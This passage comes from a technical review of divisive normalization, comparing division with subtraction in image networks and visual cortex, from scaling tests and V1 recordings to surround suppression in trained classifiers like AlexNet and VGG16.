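$$R=5\max(0,D)-2\max(0,D-10)-2.3\max(0,D-20)-0.6\max(0,D-40)$$

Between these points, the error is at most about 7. But the last segment continues indefinitely with a slope of 0.1, so at a drive of 800 the imitation's response is 170, while the divisive unit's is still just below 100. Every ReLU network has a finite number of such segments along any line through image space. After the last bend, the response rises or falls in a straight line unless the slopes cancel exactly or the unit switches off. An experiment therefore has the best chance of detecting an imitation at contrasts higher than those used in training.

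Most image classifiers have biases in this sense even if their convolutional layers have none, because batch normalization applies a fixed shift at test time. A scaling test on the output alone can also miss a division that is built into the architecture. For example, *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes a wrapper that normalizes an image, passes it through any network, and then restores the original scale. The complete system is of degree 1 even though it divides internally.

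### A divisive unit and a subtractive unit

For example, a divisive unit might respond to a drive *D* and a mask *M* with 100 *D*²/(10² + *D*² + *M*²), and a subtractive unit with max(0, *D* − *M*). At a drive of 20, a mask of 10 lowers the divisive unit's response from 80 to 67 and the subtractive unit's from 20 to 10. One cannot identify the operation from the size of the drop, because changing the weight on the mask would change the drop in either unit.

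Scaling the stimulus and the mask together distinguishes division from other kinds of suppression. Each table entry gives the response without the mask, then with it. The last column adds a unit that subtracts and then caps its response at 40, which a ReLU network with biases can implement as max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 40).

| *D* | *M* | Divisive | Subtractive | Subtractive with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
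| 10 | 5 | 50, 44 | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 80, 67 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 94, 76 | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| 80 | 40 | 98, 79 | 80, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 160 | 80 | 100, 80 | 160, 80 | 40, 40 |

The subtractive unit's responses double from row to row. The divisive unit's responses level off near 100 without the mask and near 80 with it, because the relative strength of stimulus and mask sets the limit. The unit with a ceiling also levels off, but then the mask no longer affects its response. A mask effect that persists after the responses with and without the mask have both stopped growing is therefore the useful sign of division.

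Raising only the contrast of the preferred stimulus is much less informative, because divisive and subtractive units both lose a smaller share of their response to a fixed mask as their drive grows. The first worked example showed this for a divisive unit. With a mask of 20, the subtractive unit loses 100, 50 and 25 percent of its response at drives of 20, 40 and 80.

The scaling test cannot distinguish subtraction from a ratio of degree 1, since both double when the input doubles. Comparing two units that share a pool does distinguish them, because a shared denominator preserves the ratio of the units' responses. In the earlier pair with drives of 20 and 10, a mask of 20 lowers the responses from 67 and 17 to 40 and 10, so their ratio stays at 4:1. Subtracting 5 from each drive instead leaves 15 and 5, which changes the ratio from 2:1 to 3:1.

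### Suppression without a pool in the visual cortex

Physiologists faced this ambiguity with cross-orientation suppression, the fall in a V1 cell's response when a grating at right angles overlays the preferred one. Heeger's model attributes the fall to a pool of cortical cells with other preferred orientations. Priebe and Ferster (2008), in *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex*, review evidence that most of the fall arises before the signal reaches that pool.

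A simple cell in V1 adds up input from a row of relay cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the station between the eye and the cortex. A drifting grating parallel to the row drives all the relay cells at once. When a second grating, the mask, crosses the first, bright bars fall on bright bars and dark bars on dark bars at some relay cells, which doubles the variation in light there. At others, bright bars fall on dark ones and the variation disappears. If relay cells responded linearly, the doubled responses would make up for the missing ones, and the mask would have no net effect on the simple cell.

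Real relay cells saturate, so doubling the contrast adds little to their response, and they also cannot fire at a negative rate. The missing responses therefore outweigh the gains. Priebe and Ferster compare the predicted loss with recordings from cats:

| | Strong test grating | Weak test grating |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of input from relay cells | 15% | 50% |
| Measured loss in membrane potential | 9% | 52% |
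| Measured loss in firing rate | 29% | 89% |

The larger losses in firing rate come from the spike threshold. A cell fires only to the extent that its membrane potential exceeds the threshold, so a moderate drop in potential can eliminate most of the spikes. The recordings also showed that the mask reduces the synaptic inhibition a cortical cell receives, whereas a normalization pool that worked by inhibition should increase it.

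The model predicts that the mask should raise the average membrane potential, but the recordings showed no large rise. Priebe and Ferster suggest that weakening synapses and input from other cortical cells may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, *Origins of Cross-Orientation Suppression in the Visual Cortex* also attributes most of the suppression to LGN saturation, rectification and the spike threshold. Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006) list these early nonlinearities as one of three proposed mechanisms, along with inhibition within the cortex and synaptic depression (synapses that weaken with use).

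Other models produce the same effect by different mechanisms. Koch, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* that saturation and cross-orientation suppression in cats are stronger where neighboring cells share a preferred orientation than where many orientations meet. They attribute the difference to excitation from neighboring oriented cells, balanced by inhibition from cells without a preferred orientation, rather than to normalization. The model in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding in a Dynamical System* represents each image with as few active units as possible. Its units reproduce cross-orientation suppression, including the greater effect on weak test gratings, but their responses do not saturate with contrast. The scaling test would distinguish these units from V1 cells, but a mask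 experiment would not.

The normalization equation can still be a good description of how V1 cells fire, but this is weaker evidence for a particular normalization pool than it seemed. The same caution applies to convolutional networks, where first-layer units with thresholds and ceilings feed later units that sum their outputs, much as relay cells feed a simple cell.

### What each kind of test can show

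Stimulus probes from physiology are easy to apply to a network, since an experimenter can present any image to any unit without noise. They show what the responses look like but may reveal little about the operation that produces them, as Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*. They trained small ReLU networks to predict the responses of neurons in mouse V1 to natural images. Some of the networks had an extra stage after the first layer that either subtracted a blurred copy of each channel from that channel or divided the channel by the blurred copy.

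On the main set of 161 neurons, subtraction improved the predictions modestly, and division made no significant difference. Both raised the share of model neurons with surround suppression, subtraction more so. An example neuron in the network with neither stage also showed cross-orientation suppression. Division increased the share of neurons with this effect, though the abstract reports no benefit from either stage. The division pooled only nearby positions within one channel, so this comparison doesn't test pooling across orientations.

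The scoring rule also affects which neurons count as suppressed. Deng and colleagues tested 81 combinations of contrast for the preferred and orthogonal patterns, and scored each neuron by the combination with the most suppression. If the orthogonal pattern excited a neuron in 80 combinations but reduced its response by more than 10 percent in the other one, the neuron would still count as suppressed. When a normalization index condenses many responses into one number, it can likewise be hard to tell what kind of suppression produced it.

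Standard probes may also miss part of the pool. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that least activate macaque V1 neurons have specific combinations of orientation, bar width, phase and size, and are not just gratings orthogonal to the preferred one. The pool in a trained network isn't known in advance, so searching for the most suppressive images is safer than assuming that orthogonal gratings will be enough.

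Fitting the normalization equation to a unit's responses uses more of the data than testing the unit with a few chosen probes. It also estimates the exponent, the constant and the pool weights, which the optimality accounts make predictions about. But an equation with many free weights can fit responses produced without division. For example, it would fit the four-ReLU imitation well up to a drive of 80. A fair comparison gives a subtractive model and a saturating model as much freedom as the divisive one, fits all three at low and medium contrasts, and tests them at higher contrasts and on new combinations of stimuli. Fitting the equation to simulated subtractive units also helps, because if it fits them equally well, a good fit to the real network is little evidence of division.

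Measuring the dependence that remains between units can show whether a layer has removed shared scale, but it can't establish that the layer divides. We can record the layer's responses to natural images and check whether the spread of one unit's response still grows with the size of another's. If this bow-tie pattern is much weaker after the layer than before it, the layer has removed some of the shared scale, as the redundancy account predicts. It could have done so without dividing, since the circuit that Lipshutz and Simoncelli trained reduces dependence with inhibitory neurons that subtract. A layer could also divide and fail the test, because Lyu's formulas show that division increases dependence when the pool contains only a few filters. Rectification makes the dependence harder to measure, because a unit that is silent for most images has little spread to compare.

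Interventions test for division most directly. In a network with a built-in division, we can remove one component while holding the denominator at its original value. In the earlier RMSNorm example, setting the second entry of (3, 4, 0, 0) to zero raises the first output from 1.2 to 2. If we make the same change but keep dividing by the original root mean square of 2.5, the first output stays at 1.2, so the entire increase of 0.8 comes from the change in the denominator. In a real network, the removed component usually also affects later layers directly, and comparing runs with and without the frozen denominator isolates the part due to division. Researchers have used this frozen-denominator method to study the final normalization in language models.

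A network with learned normalization has no explicit denominator to freeze. An experimenter must first find units whose activity follows the strength of the supposed pool, then show the mask while holding those units at the values they have without it. If the suppression disappears, these units carry it. Setting them to a range of values while varying the drive then shows whether they scale the response or subtract from it. The values should stay within the range that real images produce, because combinations of activity that never normally occur can push the network into behavior that training never shaped.

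### Three claims and the controls they need

Papers on normalization in networks often move from a claim about responses to a claim about the circuit or its purpose. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The behavior looks normalized | The equation predicts responses to new and rescaled stimuli better than subtraction or simple saturation does |
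| The mechanism divides | Changing the pool signal alone rescales the responses of several units by a common factor |
| The function is the one a theory names | Normalization weakens when training no longer rewards that function, and disabling it impairs that function in particular |

To attribute any of this to training, we also need to run the same analysis on a control network with the same architecture but random weights. Even an untrained image classifier can seem to average its responses to several objects. How experimenters choose stimuli makes such results more likely. If they search thousands of patterns for the one that excites a unit most, many changes to that pattern will lower the response, whether or not the unit has a suppressive pool. They should therefore repeat the search for each untrained unit instead of reusing the trained network's stimuli. They also need several random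 starting points to see how much the result varies by chance.

An untrained ReLU network with zero biases can be a clear control for contrast saturation. Until its biases change, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so its responses can't level off as contrast rises. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) points out that such a network must change its biases during training to represent almost any function of interest. If the network has no built-in division and its responses level off after training, training produced the leveling. This argument doesn't cover suppression by a mask, because a bias-free network with random weights can already show such suppression.

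Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that training matters, but not which part of training was responsible. To identify that part, experimenters must retrain the network without the pressure thought to cause normalization. They can test the redundancy account by equalizing local contrast across the training set, and the marginalization account by keeping the reliability of the inputs constant. If the account being tested is right, the retrained network should normalize less.

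But a network retrained on images with equalized contrast has never seen very high or low contrast, so its responses to such images may be erratic for the reason that Mohan and colleagues identified in denoisers with biases. It might fail to normalize them only because they are new to it. An experiment could avoid this problem by equalizing the contrast of small patches and then giving each patch a new contrast at random. The network would still see the full range of contrasts, but filters in different patches would no longer share a scale. If redundancy shaped the pool, the pool should shrink to about the size of a patch.

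Disabling the normalization in a trained network is another way to test its function. A higher overall loss would be weak evidence, because almost any damage to a network raises the loss. If normalization serves to reduce redundancy, disabling it should make responses more dependent on one another. If it serves marginalization, the network's estimates of its own uncertainty should stop tracking the reliability of the inputs, even on trials where its best estimate remains correct.

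## Which pools do networks learn when division is built in?

When a layer has division built in and the pool weights are learned, we can read the learned pool directly from the trained model. How to interpret that pool depends on the training objective. Researchers have fitted built-in divisions to the statistics of photographs, to recordings from visual cortex, and to tasks such as labeling images. Only training on a task can show which pool is useful for it, and in those networks designers have usually fixed most of the pool before training.

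### A pool fitted to photographs

Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2015), in *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation*, trained a division to turn patches of natural images into independent Gaussian responses. Their transform, generalized divisive normalization (GDN), applies linear filters *H* to an image *x* and then divides each filter's response *z_i*:

$$y_i=\frac{z_i}{\left(\beta_i+\sum_j\gamma_{ij}\,|z_j|^{\alpha_{ij}}\right)^{\varepsilon_i}},\qquad z=Hx$$

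Training determines the filters, the constants β_i, the pool weights γ_ij, and the exponents α and ε. If every α is 2 and every ε is ½, the formula is the one derived from the Gaussian scale mixture, except that each unit has its own constant and pool.

The free exponents let the output keep growing instead of reaching the ceiling that Sinz and Bethge found to limit ordinary division. For example, with α = 2 and ε = 0.4, making a strong patch ten times stronger multiplies every response by about 1.6.

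Training minimizes the average over image patches of

$$\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right|$$

Penalizing the squared length of *y* favors small responses. The determinant measures how much the transform spreads similar patches apart, so rewarding a large determinant keeps the responses from collapsing to zero. Apart from a constant that depends only on the images, the average equals the negentropy of the responses, which measures how far their joint distribution is from that of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1.

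On patches of 16 by 16 pixels, GDN reduced negentropy by 2.43 nats per pixel. A restricted version that divided each response only by a function of itself reduced it by 2.04 nats, and a version with one equally weighted pool for all units reduced it by 2.11. These figures don't measure how much dependence remains, because that would require the entropy of the images, which is hard to estimate. Negentropy also falls when each response individually becomes more Gaussian, even if the responses remain just as dependent on one another.

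Ballé and colleagues measured dependence more directly, using pairs of responses from one oriented filter at positions up to 1,024 pixels apart. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all the dependence between close neighbors, but it could add dependence between distant responses, which depend little on each other to begin with. GDN left very little dependence at any distance, since it can give a distant response a small weight or none.

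The paper doesn't show the fitted weights. It says only that the interactions don't resemble any of the simpler models that are special cases of GDN. This rules out a pool containing only the unit itself, a single uniform pool, and separate groups with a uniform pool each, but it doesn't show which filters normalize which.

Ballé and colleagues also applied a second set of filters to the normalized responses, then divided the results again. The new filters' responses again had more extreme values than a Gaussian, though fewer than in the first stage, and the second division made them nearly Gaussian. This preliminary result suggests that division could remain useful in deeper layers, at least for a network trained to produce independent responses.

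### A pool fitted to neurons

*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* trained a model to predict spikes recorded from 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The macaques saw 7,250 images for 60 milliseconds each. A fifth of the images were photographs, and the rest were synthetic textures that preserved some of the photographs' statistics.

The model applies 32 filters at every position, sets negative responses to zero, and raises the others to a learned power. It then divides each result by a learned constant plus a weighted sum of the activity of all 32 filters. To predict a neuron's response, it takes a weighted sum of these normalized responses and passes it through a fitted output curve. The weights in this second sum cannot be negative, so the model cannot produce suppression by subtracting one filter's output from another's.

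The researchers scored each model by the share of response variance it predicted, leaving out the trial-to-trial noise that no model could predict:

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 16.3% |
| One layer of filters, no division | 46.6% |
| The same layer with an equally weighted pool | 48.9% |
| The same layer with a learned pool | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

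The abstract also reports that the divisive model outperformed wavelet-based features, but gives no number. Learned division closed about half of the gap between the single layer and the deep network. More than three quarters of this gain came from having any divisor, since the equally weighted pool was only 0.7 points behind the learned one. The experimenters had also given the central part of every image the same mean and contrast, so dividing out differences in overall contrast could help less than it would in ordinary scenes.

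The researchers described the learned pool by multiplying each weight by the average activity of the filter it applies to. Filters within 45 degrees of a unit's preferred orientation contributed 1.5 times as much to its denominator as the other oriented filters did. Filters within 10 degrees contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. A small part of this preference comes from the uneven distribution of the filters' orientations, because equal weights still gave a ratio of 1.1 in the 45-degree comparison. The preference also extends beyond orientation, since filters whose patterns overlapped positively contributed 1.9 times as much as those whose patterns overlapped negatively.

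Heeger's model lacks this preference, but the weights that Schwartz and Simoncelli derived from natural images show it. Earlier experiments with gratings had mostly found suppression that did not depend on the mask's orientation. Most of those experiments used cats, and gratings lack the statistical structure of natural images, so either the species or the stimuli could explain the disagreement.

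The recordings give little information about how far the pool extends in space. The images faded out beyond the central degree of the visual field, and the fitted model showed almost no surround suppression, about 1.6 percent on average. Letting the pool cover a wider area made the predictions worse.

The researchers also tested the models with masks at right angles to each neuron's preferred pattern. In the divisive model, half of the neurons lost at least 10 percent of their response for some combination of contrasts. This criterion is lenient, but almost no neurons in the single-layer model without division met it. Some neurons in the three-layer network also met it. The paper suggests that this network's deeper layers approximate division, but they may instead subtract, since the network's readout could use negative weights.

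This pool describes macaque V1, because the network was trained only to predict V1 responses. A network trained to recognize objects might learn a different pool. The fit also can't show why the brain's pool gives more weight to similar features, even though redundancy reduction predicts this weighting.

### Networks trained on tasks

Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote batch, layer and divisive normalization as one operation on a unit's summed input *z_j*:

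$$v_j=z_j-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in A_j} z_i,\qquad \tilde z_j=\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\operatorname*{mean}_{k\in B_j} v_k^2}}$$

The sets *A_j* and *B_j* cover one channel across the batch in batch normalization and the whole layer in layer normalization. For divisive normalization, Ren and colleagues used a small window of positions around the unit, across all channels. The constant σ is sizable in the divisive version but zero or nearly zero in ordinary batch and layer normalization. The designers choose the sets, and every member has equal weight.

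They tested these operations in a small convolutional network trained on two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with 10 categories in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. In some versions, they added a penalty on the absolute size of the activity *v_j*. Accuracy on new images was as follows:

| Normalization | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 44.1% |
| Batch | 78.1% | 48.1% |
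| Layer | 72.1% | 42.5% |
| Layer, with a sizable constant | 80.8% | 48.6% |
| Divisive | 80.6% | 48.9% |
| Divisive, with the activity penalty | 81.2% | 50.7% |
| Batch, with a sizable constant and the penalty | 81.8% | 51.6% |

This network was less accurate with ordinary layer normalization than with no normalization. With a sizable constant and no learned gain or shift, layer normalization matched the accuracy of local division. So the constant mattered much more here than whether the pool covered a small window or the whole layer. The activity penalty also raised the unnormalized network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.7 to 78.4 percent.

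Division worked less well in ResNet-32, a deeper classifier designed to use batch normalization. Replacing batch normalization with division lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.8 to 66.6 percent, although Ren and colleagues had not tuned the settings for the new version. Letting each layer learn its own σ raised the divisive network's accuracy by 1.3 points. The learned σ tended to fall with depth and approached zero in the last convolutional layer. Unless activity shrinks equally fast, early layers keep some information about input strength, as V1 does, while the last convolutional layer discards nearly all of it.

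Even with a fixed window, training could shape the pool by determining what neighboring units compute. Ren and colleagues applied division to recurrent language models, which read a text word by word and carry a vector of activity from each word to the next. Each unit's pool was its neighbors in this vector. The order of the units means nothing before training, so related units could in principle end up next to each other. Ren and colleagues compared performance but didn't examine whether this happened.

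*Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization* (Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani, 2024) cites further work in which convolutional image networks with divisive normalization outperformed those with batch, layer or group normalization. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show what the division contributes. The normalized responses may represent the image better, or the division may only make it easier for gradient descent to find good weights.

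The experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that normalization both changes what a network learns to represent and makes optimization easier. The constant and the activity penalty each made the first-layer filters' responses more independent, even when measured before the division, so they changed the learned representation itself. But the normalized language models also started with a learning rate ten times that of the unnormalized ones, so easier optimization may have contributed too. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to normalize the activity without changing how errors reach the weights.

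### Normalizing the errors

In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers to classify small images of clothing, each randomly brightened or darkened. Built-in LayerNorm improved accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely. The researchers then replaced LayerNorm with two groups of inhibitory units, one that subtracted and one that divided. They trained these units separately to keep the mean of the other units' activity near 0 and its mean square near 1.

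The inhibitory units learned to normalize the activity well, but accuracy remained below that of the LayerNorm networks. The two kinds of network had similar activity but different weight updates. With ordinary LayerNorm, gradient descent takes into account that changing a weight also changes the mean and the divisor. Eyono and colleagues had blocked the gradient through the inhibitory units, so the remaining weights were updated as if the amounts subtracted and divided by were fixed.

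Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients, sends an error signal δ_i back to each unit from the layers above. LayerNorm changes these errors to

$$\hat\delta_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}\left(\delta_i-\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j-\frac{\hat z_i}{n}\sum_j\delta_j\hat z_j\right)$$

Here *ẑ_i* is the unit's normalized activity, *n* is the number of units, σ² is the variance of their activity before normalization, and *c* is a tiny constant. Raising every unit's input by the same amount leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, so the formula subtracts the mean error, which would only shift all the inputs together. Scaling every unit's deviation from the mean by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged, so the formula removes the part of the error that is proportional to *ẑ_i* across units.

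Suppose four units have normalized activities of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and their errors are 3, 1, 1 and −1. Subtracting the mean error leaves 2, 0, 0 and −2. Removing the part proportional to the activity then leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1. If σ is 2, the final errors are half these values.

Applying this formula to the errors in the inhibitory networks raised their accuracy to the level of LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean error was enough by itself, both with no brightness changes and with the largest ones. Rescaling the errors or removing the activity pattern had little effect alone. The benefit to learning therefore came from subtracting the mean error during backpropagation, not from dividing the activity.

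This conclusion may not extend to other disturbances. Changing the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, except those that reach pure black or white, and subtracting a mean is well suited to correcting that. Eyono and colleagues acknowledge that natural images also differ in variance, which might make division more important. Repeating the experiment with random contrast would test this.

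### Putting the divisor in the right place

Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps*, asked when a neuron that divides can read out information better than one that subtracts, given the same inputs. Neurons receive input on branching fibers called dendrites, where some inhibition works by shunting, which weakens nearby excitation roughly by division. In their model, a single branch with excitation *E* and inhibition *I* produces *E*/(1 + *E* + *I*). If the neuron only has to decide whether this exceeds a threshold τ, the division adds nothing:

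$$\frac{E}{1+E+I}>\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E-\rho I>\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, both versions respond exactly when *E* exceeds *I* by more than 1. Division can have an advantage only when the size of the output matters or several branches are combined.

Safaai and colleagues designed such a combination as a tree of branches. The inputs to each branch varied in strength together, and the divisors tracked these variations. In one comparison, the tree's readout was 4.57 percentage points more accurate than the best linear decoder fitted to the same inputs. When they assigned the divisors to the wrong inputs, the tree was 2.08 points less accurate than the linear decoder. Correct placement helped most when there were as many divisors as independently varying disturbances. With enough labeled examples, flexible nonlinear decoders became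 more accurate than the tree.

They found a similar pattern in features from an image classifier that they did not train further. When they multiplied groups of features by random gains, dividing each group by its own mean improved the readout over no normalization. Group normalization, a standard built-in method, did about as well. Enough noise in the divisor reversed the benefit.

These experiments concern the readout of information, and their designers chose where the divisors went. On a task with a distracting input, dividing networks were 2.64 points more accurate than subtracting networks, but the advantage disappeared once both kinds had the same number of connections and comparable activation ranges. Still, the results suggest that a task should favor pools of units whose responses share a disturbance. In the redundancy account, the same principle gives filters with a common scale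 large mutual weights, but here it applies to any shared gain that makes the answer harder to read out.

### Division keeps a recurrent circuit stable

In a recurrent network, activity feeds back into the units that produced it, and a small change can grow with every cycle. The gradients can grow in the same way during training, so engineers often cap their size, which they call gradient clipping. Rawat and colleagues studied a recurrent circuit that avoids this problem by dividing. With equal input gains *b* and a common constant σ, the activities *y_i* of its excitatory neurons and *a_i* of its inhibitory neurons follow

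$$\tau_y\frac{dy_i}{dt}=-\sqrt{a_i}\,y_i+b\,z_i,\qquad \tau_a\frac{da_i}{dt}=-a_i+b^2\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j^2a_j$$

where *z_i* is the input drive, the *w_ij* are the pool weights, and the τ's determine how fast the activities change. When the circuit settles, both rates of change are zero. The equation for *y_i* then gives *y_i* = *bz_i*/√*a_i*, so each *y_j*²*a_j* equals *b*²*z_j*². Substituting this into the equation for *a_i* gives

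$$y_i=\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}z_j^2}}$$

The circuit performs divisive normalization through feedback. When excitatory activity rises, inhibitory activity rises in response and makes the excitatory activity decay faster.

Rawat and colleagues proved that this circuit returns to its settled state after any small enough disturbance. The proof holds for all inputs, time constants and nonnegative pool weights, as long as each excitatory neuron excites only itself. When excitatory neurons can also excite one another, the proof covers only a circuit with one neuron of each type, though simulations suggest that larger circuits remain stable too.

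The researchers then trained versions of the circuit without gradient clipping. These circuits classified static images better than other models of biological circuits did, and performed about as well on sequences as LSTMs, a widely used kind of recurrent network. The architectures compared differ in more than division, so these results don't isolate its contribution. The proof gives a reason to divide that doesn't depend on natural images, but it doesn't favor any particular pool, because the circuit is stable with any set of nonnegative weights.

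### A sense of number without training

Built-in division can also produce abilities that could easily be mistaken for learned ones. In *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, Park, Huber and Serences (2022) showed images of dots to a single layer of filters of six sizes, each comparing a spot with its surroundings. They set the filters and the pool weights by hand, without any training. They varied the number, size and spacing of the dots independently and added up the responses of all the units.

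Without division, the total response followed the combined area of the dots, so number and size affected it equally. Dividing each unit's response by activity from nearby positions and all filter sizes made number the main influence. Relative to the average response, the slope was 0.577 for number, 0.065 for size and 0.032 for spacing.

The change occurs because a dot's total normalized response levels off as the dot grows. Suppose each dot drives just one unit, the dots are too far apart to share a pool, and the constant is 1. A dot with a drive of 10 contributes 10/11, or 0.91, to the total. Doubling the drive raises this by only 5 percent, to 20/21, or 0.95, while adding a second dot doubles the total.

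The same model reproduces several errors that people make when they estimate numbers. Its total response was 6 percent lower for irregularly spaced dots than for regularly spaced ones, and 3 percent lower when the dots formed groups. In both cases some dots lie close together, so their pools overlap and the responses to them suppress each other more. When Park and colleagues added a second division, by recent activity, the response to ten dots fell by 29 percent after a display of twenty dots and rose by 27 percent after a display of five.

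The model was untrained but carefully designed, and its filters are as necessary as its division. Even so, the result means that sensitivity to number in a trained network with built-in division need not come from training. Park and colleagues also cite a study that found number-sensitive units in an untrained AlexNet, whose original design includes division across channels. Showing that such an ability was learned therefore requires comparing the trained network with the same network given random weights. Freezing each denominator in the trained network at its average value would show how much the division contributes.

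## Do image classifiers learn surround suppression?

Trained image classifiers show surround suppression, even when their convolutional layers contain no division. As in V1, the suppression tends to be strongest when the surround resembles the center. The main evidence comes from *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity* (Pan, DeForge and Schwartz, 2023), which tested two classifiers with experiments that physiologists had designed for macaques. It is less clear that the networks have learned anything like division, and most of the evidence points to subtraction.

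Pan and colleagues trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and VGG16, which has thirteen, to label photographs. They replaced the original AlexNet's built-in division, which would have made any suppression hard to interpret, with batch normalization. At test time, batch normalization only applies a constant gain and shift. Their VGG16 has no normalization before the softmax at its output, so neither network can divide one unit's response by another's in the layers they studied.

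### Where the center ends

Every pixel in a network unit's receptive field can drive the unit, so Pan and colleagues had to draw the border between center and surround themselves. They tested the middle unit of each channel with gratings of 12 orientations, 24 bar widths and three sizes. They then enlarged the grating that drove the unit most strongly, step by step. They defined the center as the smallest circle that brought the response to 95 percent of its maximum, and the surround as the rest of the receptive field beyond a small gap.

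The grating experiments included only units whose center spanned between 30 and 70 percent of the receptive field and whose responses varied with orientation. About half the units qualified beyond the second layer of AlexNet and the fifth layer of VGG16. Few qualified in earlier layers, where the receptive fields are small. A unit in the fourth layer of VGG16 receives input from only 14 by 14 pixels, so a center half that wide leaves a surround of 3.5 pixels on each side. By the tenth layer, the receptive field is 92 pixels wide.

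This selection somewhat favors suppression. A unit whose response keeps growing until the grating fills its receptive field has no surround by this definition, and the 70 percent limit excludes it. The averages therefore describe only the units that had room for a surround, rather than whole layers.

### Gratings in the surround

Pan and colleagues kept the preferred grating in the center and rotated the grating around it. In most layers, the average response was lowest when the two orientations matched and highest when they differed. In some layers of VGG16, a surround with a different orientation even raised the response. The third layer of AlexNet and the tenth layer of VGG16 came closest to the amount of suppression in V1.

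They also computed each unit's suppression index, the share of its peak response that it loses as its preferred grating grows. Most units had an index close to 1 in the trained networks and close to 0 in networks with random weights, where the orientation of the surround made no difference on average. This comparison, which they illustrate with one layer of each network, is the best evidence that training produces the effect.

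The averaged response to the center grating alone peaks at the preferred orientation even in untrained networks, because the researchers aligned every unit's best orientation before averaging. Random noise aligned this way would also produce a peak, so a more useful test is whether the orientations that excite a unit when shown in the center also suppress it most when shown in the surround. In V1 recordings, the correlation between the center and surround response curves was −0.86. It was also negative on average in every layer of the trained networks, but in the untrained networks the two curves were unrelated.

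Individual units varied widely. One unit had two preferred orientations, and surrounds at those two orientations suppressed it most. In other units, the most suppressive surround orientation differed from the preferred orientation. Some units responded to the surround alone.

### Drawing the most suppressive surround

Gratings are a poor probe for deeper layers, whose units respond best to complicated patterns and are only weakly selective for orientation. Pan and colleagues therefore generated their stimuli by optimization. They started with a gray surround and adjusted the center by gradient ascent until the unit responded as strongly as possible. They then held the center constant and adjusted the surround to lower or raise the response as far as possible. Without constraints, such a search usually produces fine-grained noise, so they gave the images the typical frequency content of natural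 scenes and shifted them randomly by a few pixels during the search.

For most units, the most suppressive surround looked like the center, and the most facilitating surround looked different. The suppressive surround could match the center in color, stripe width or line shape. If the center contained a swirl, for example, the suppressive surround might contain several swirls. This pattern often failed when the surround had a particular geometric arrangement or contained object-like shapes. In untrained networks, the same procedure produced only noise.

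The average colors of the center and the suppressive surround were positively correlated in all layers, while those of the center and the facilitating surround were negatively correlated. The researchers compared other features of the center and surround using an early layer of another classifier, ResNet50. The results of this comparison depend on the layer chosen, and the difference between suppressive and facilitating surrounds was consistent only in the early and middle layers of VGG16. The claim that deeper units match complex patterns therefore relies more on color and on visual inspection.

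The search also favors subtraction over division. Pan and colleagues minimized each unit's summed input before the ReLU, because the gradient vanishes when the ReLU outputs zero. Dividing a positive sum can never make it negative, so a surround that subtracts enough to push the sum below zero will always score better.

### When the center changes

In V1, the most suppressive surround often has the same orientation as the center, even when that isn't the cell's preferred orientation. The normalization equation with constant pool weights doesn't predict this, because a surround affects the response only through the denominator. The surround that drives the pool most should therefore suppress most, whatever is in the center.

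Pan and colleagues rotated the center grating 15, 30 and 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. From about the sixth layer of VGG16 onward, the most suppressive surround orientation moved with the center on average, though the effect was weaker in AlexNet. When they swapped the color channels of the preferred center, the most suppressive surround in the later layers of VGG16 tended to take on the new colors. They also exchanged entire center patterns among five units in the tenth layer, and some of these units preferred a surround that matched the new pattern. Other units did not follow the center, and a few shifted in the opposite direction.

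They explain the effect with two layers that only subtract and rectify. Suppose that unit 1 prefers horizontal stripes and unit 2 prefers vertical stripes. Each unit's input is 1 when its preferred pattern is in the center and −0.8 when the pattern is in the surround, and neither responds to the other's pattern. After a ReLU, an output unit adds their responses, giving unit 1 more weight. The explanation doesn't depend on the exact weights, so take 1 and 0.5:

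| Center | Surround | Unit 1 before ReLU | Unit 2 before ReLU | Output | Output without the ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal | Horizontal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Horizontal | Vertical | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Vertical | None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical | Vertical | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vertical | Horizontal | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

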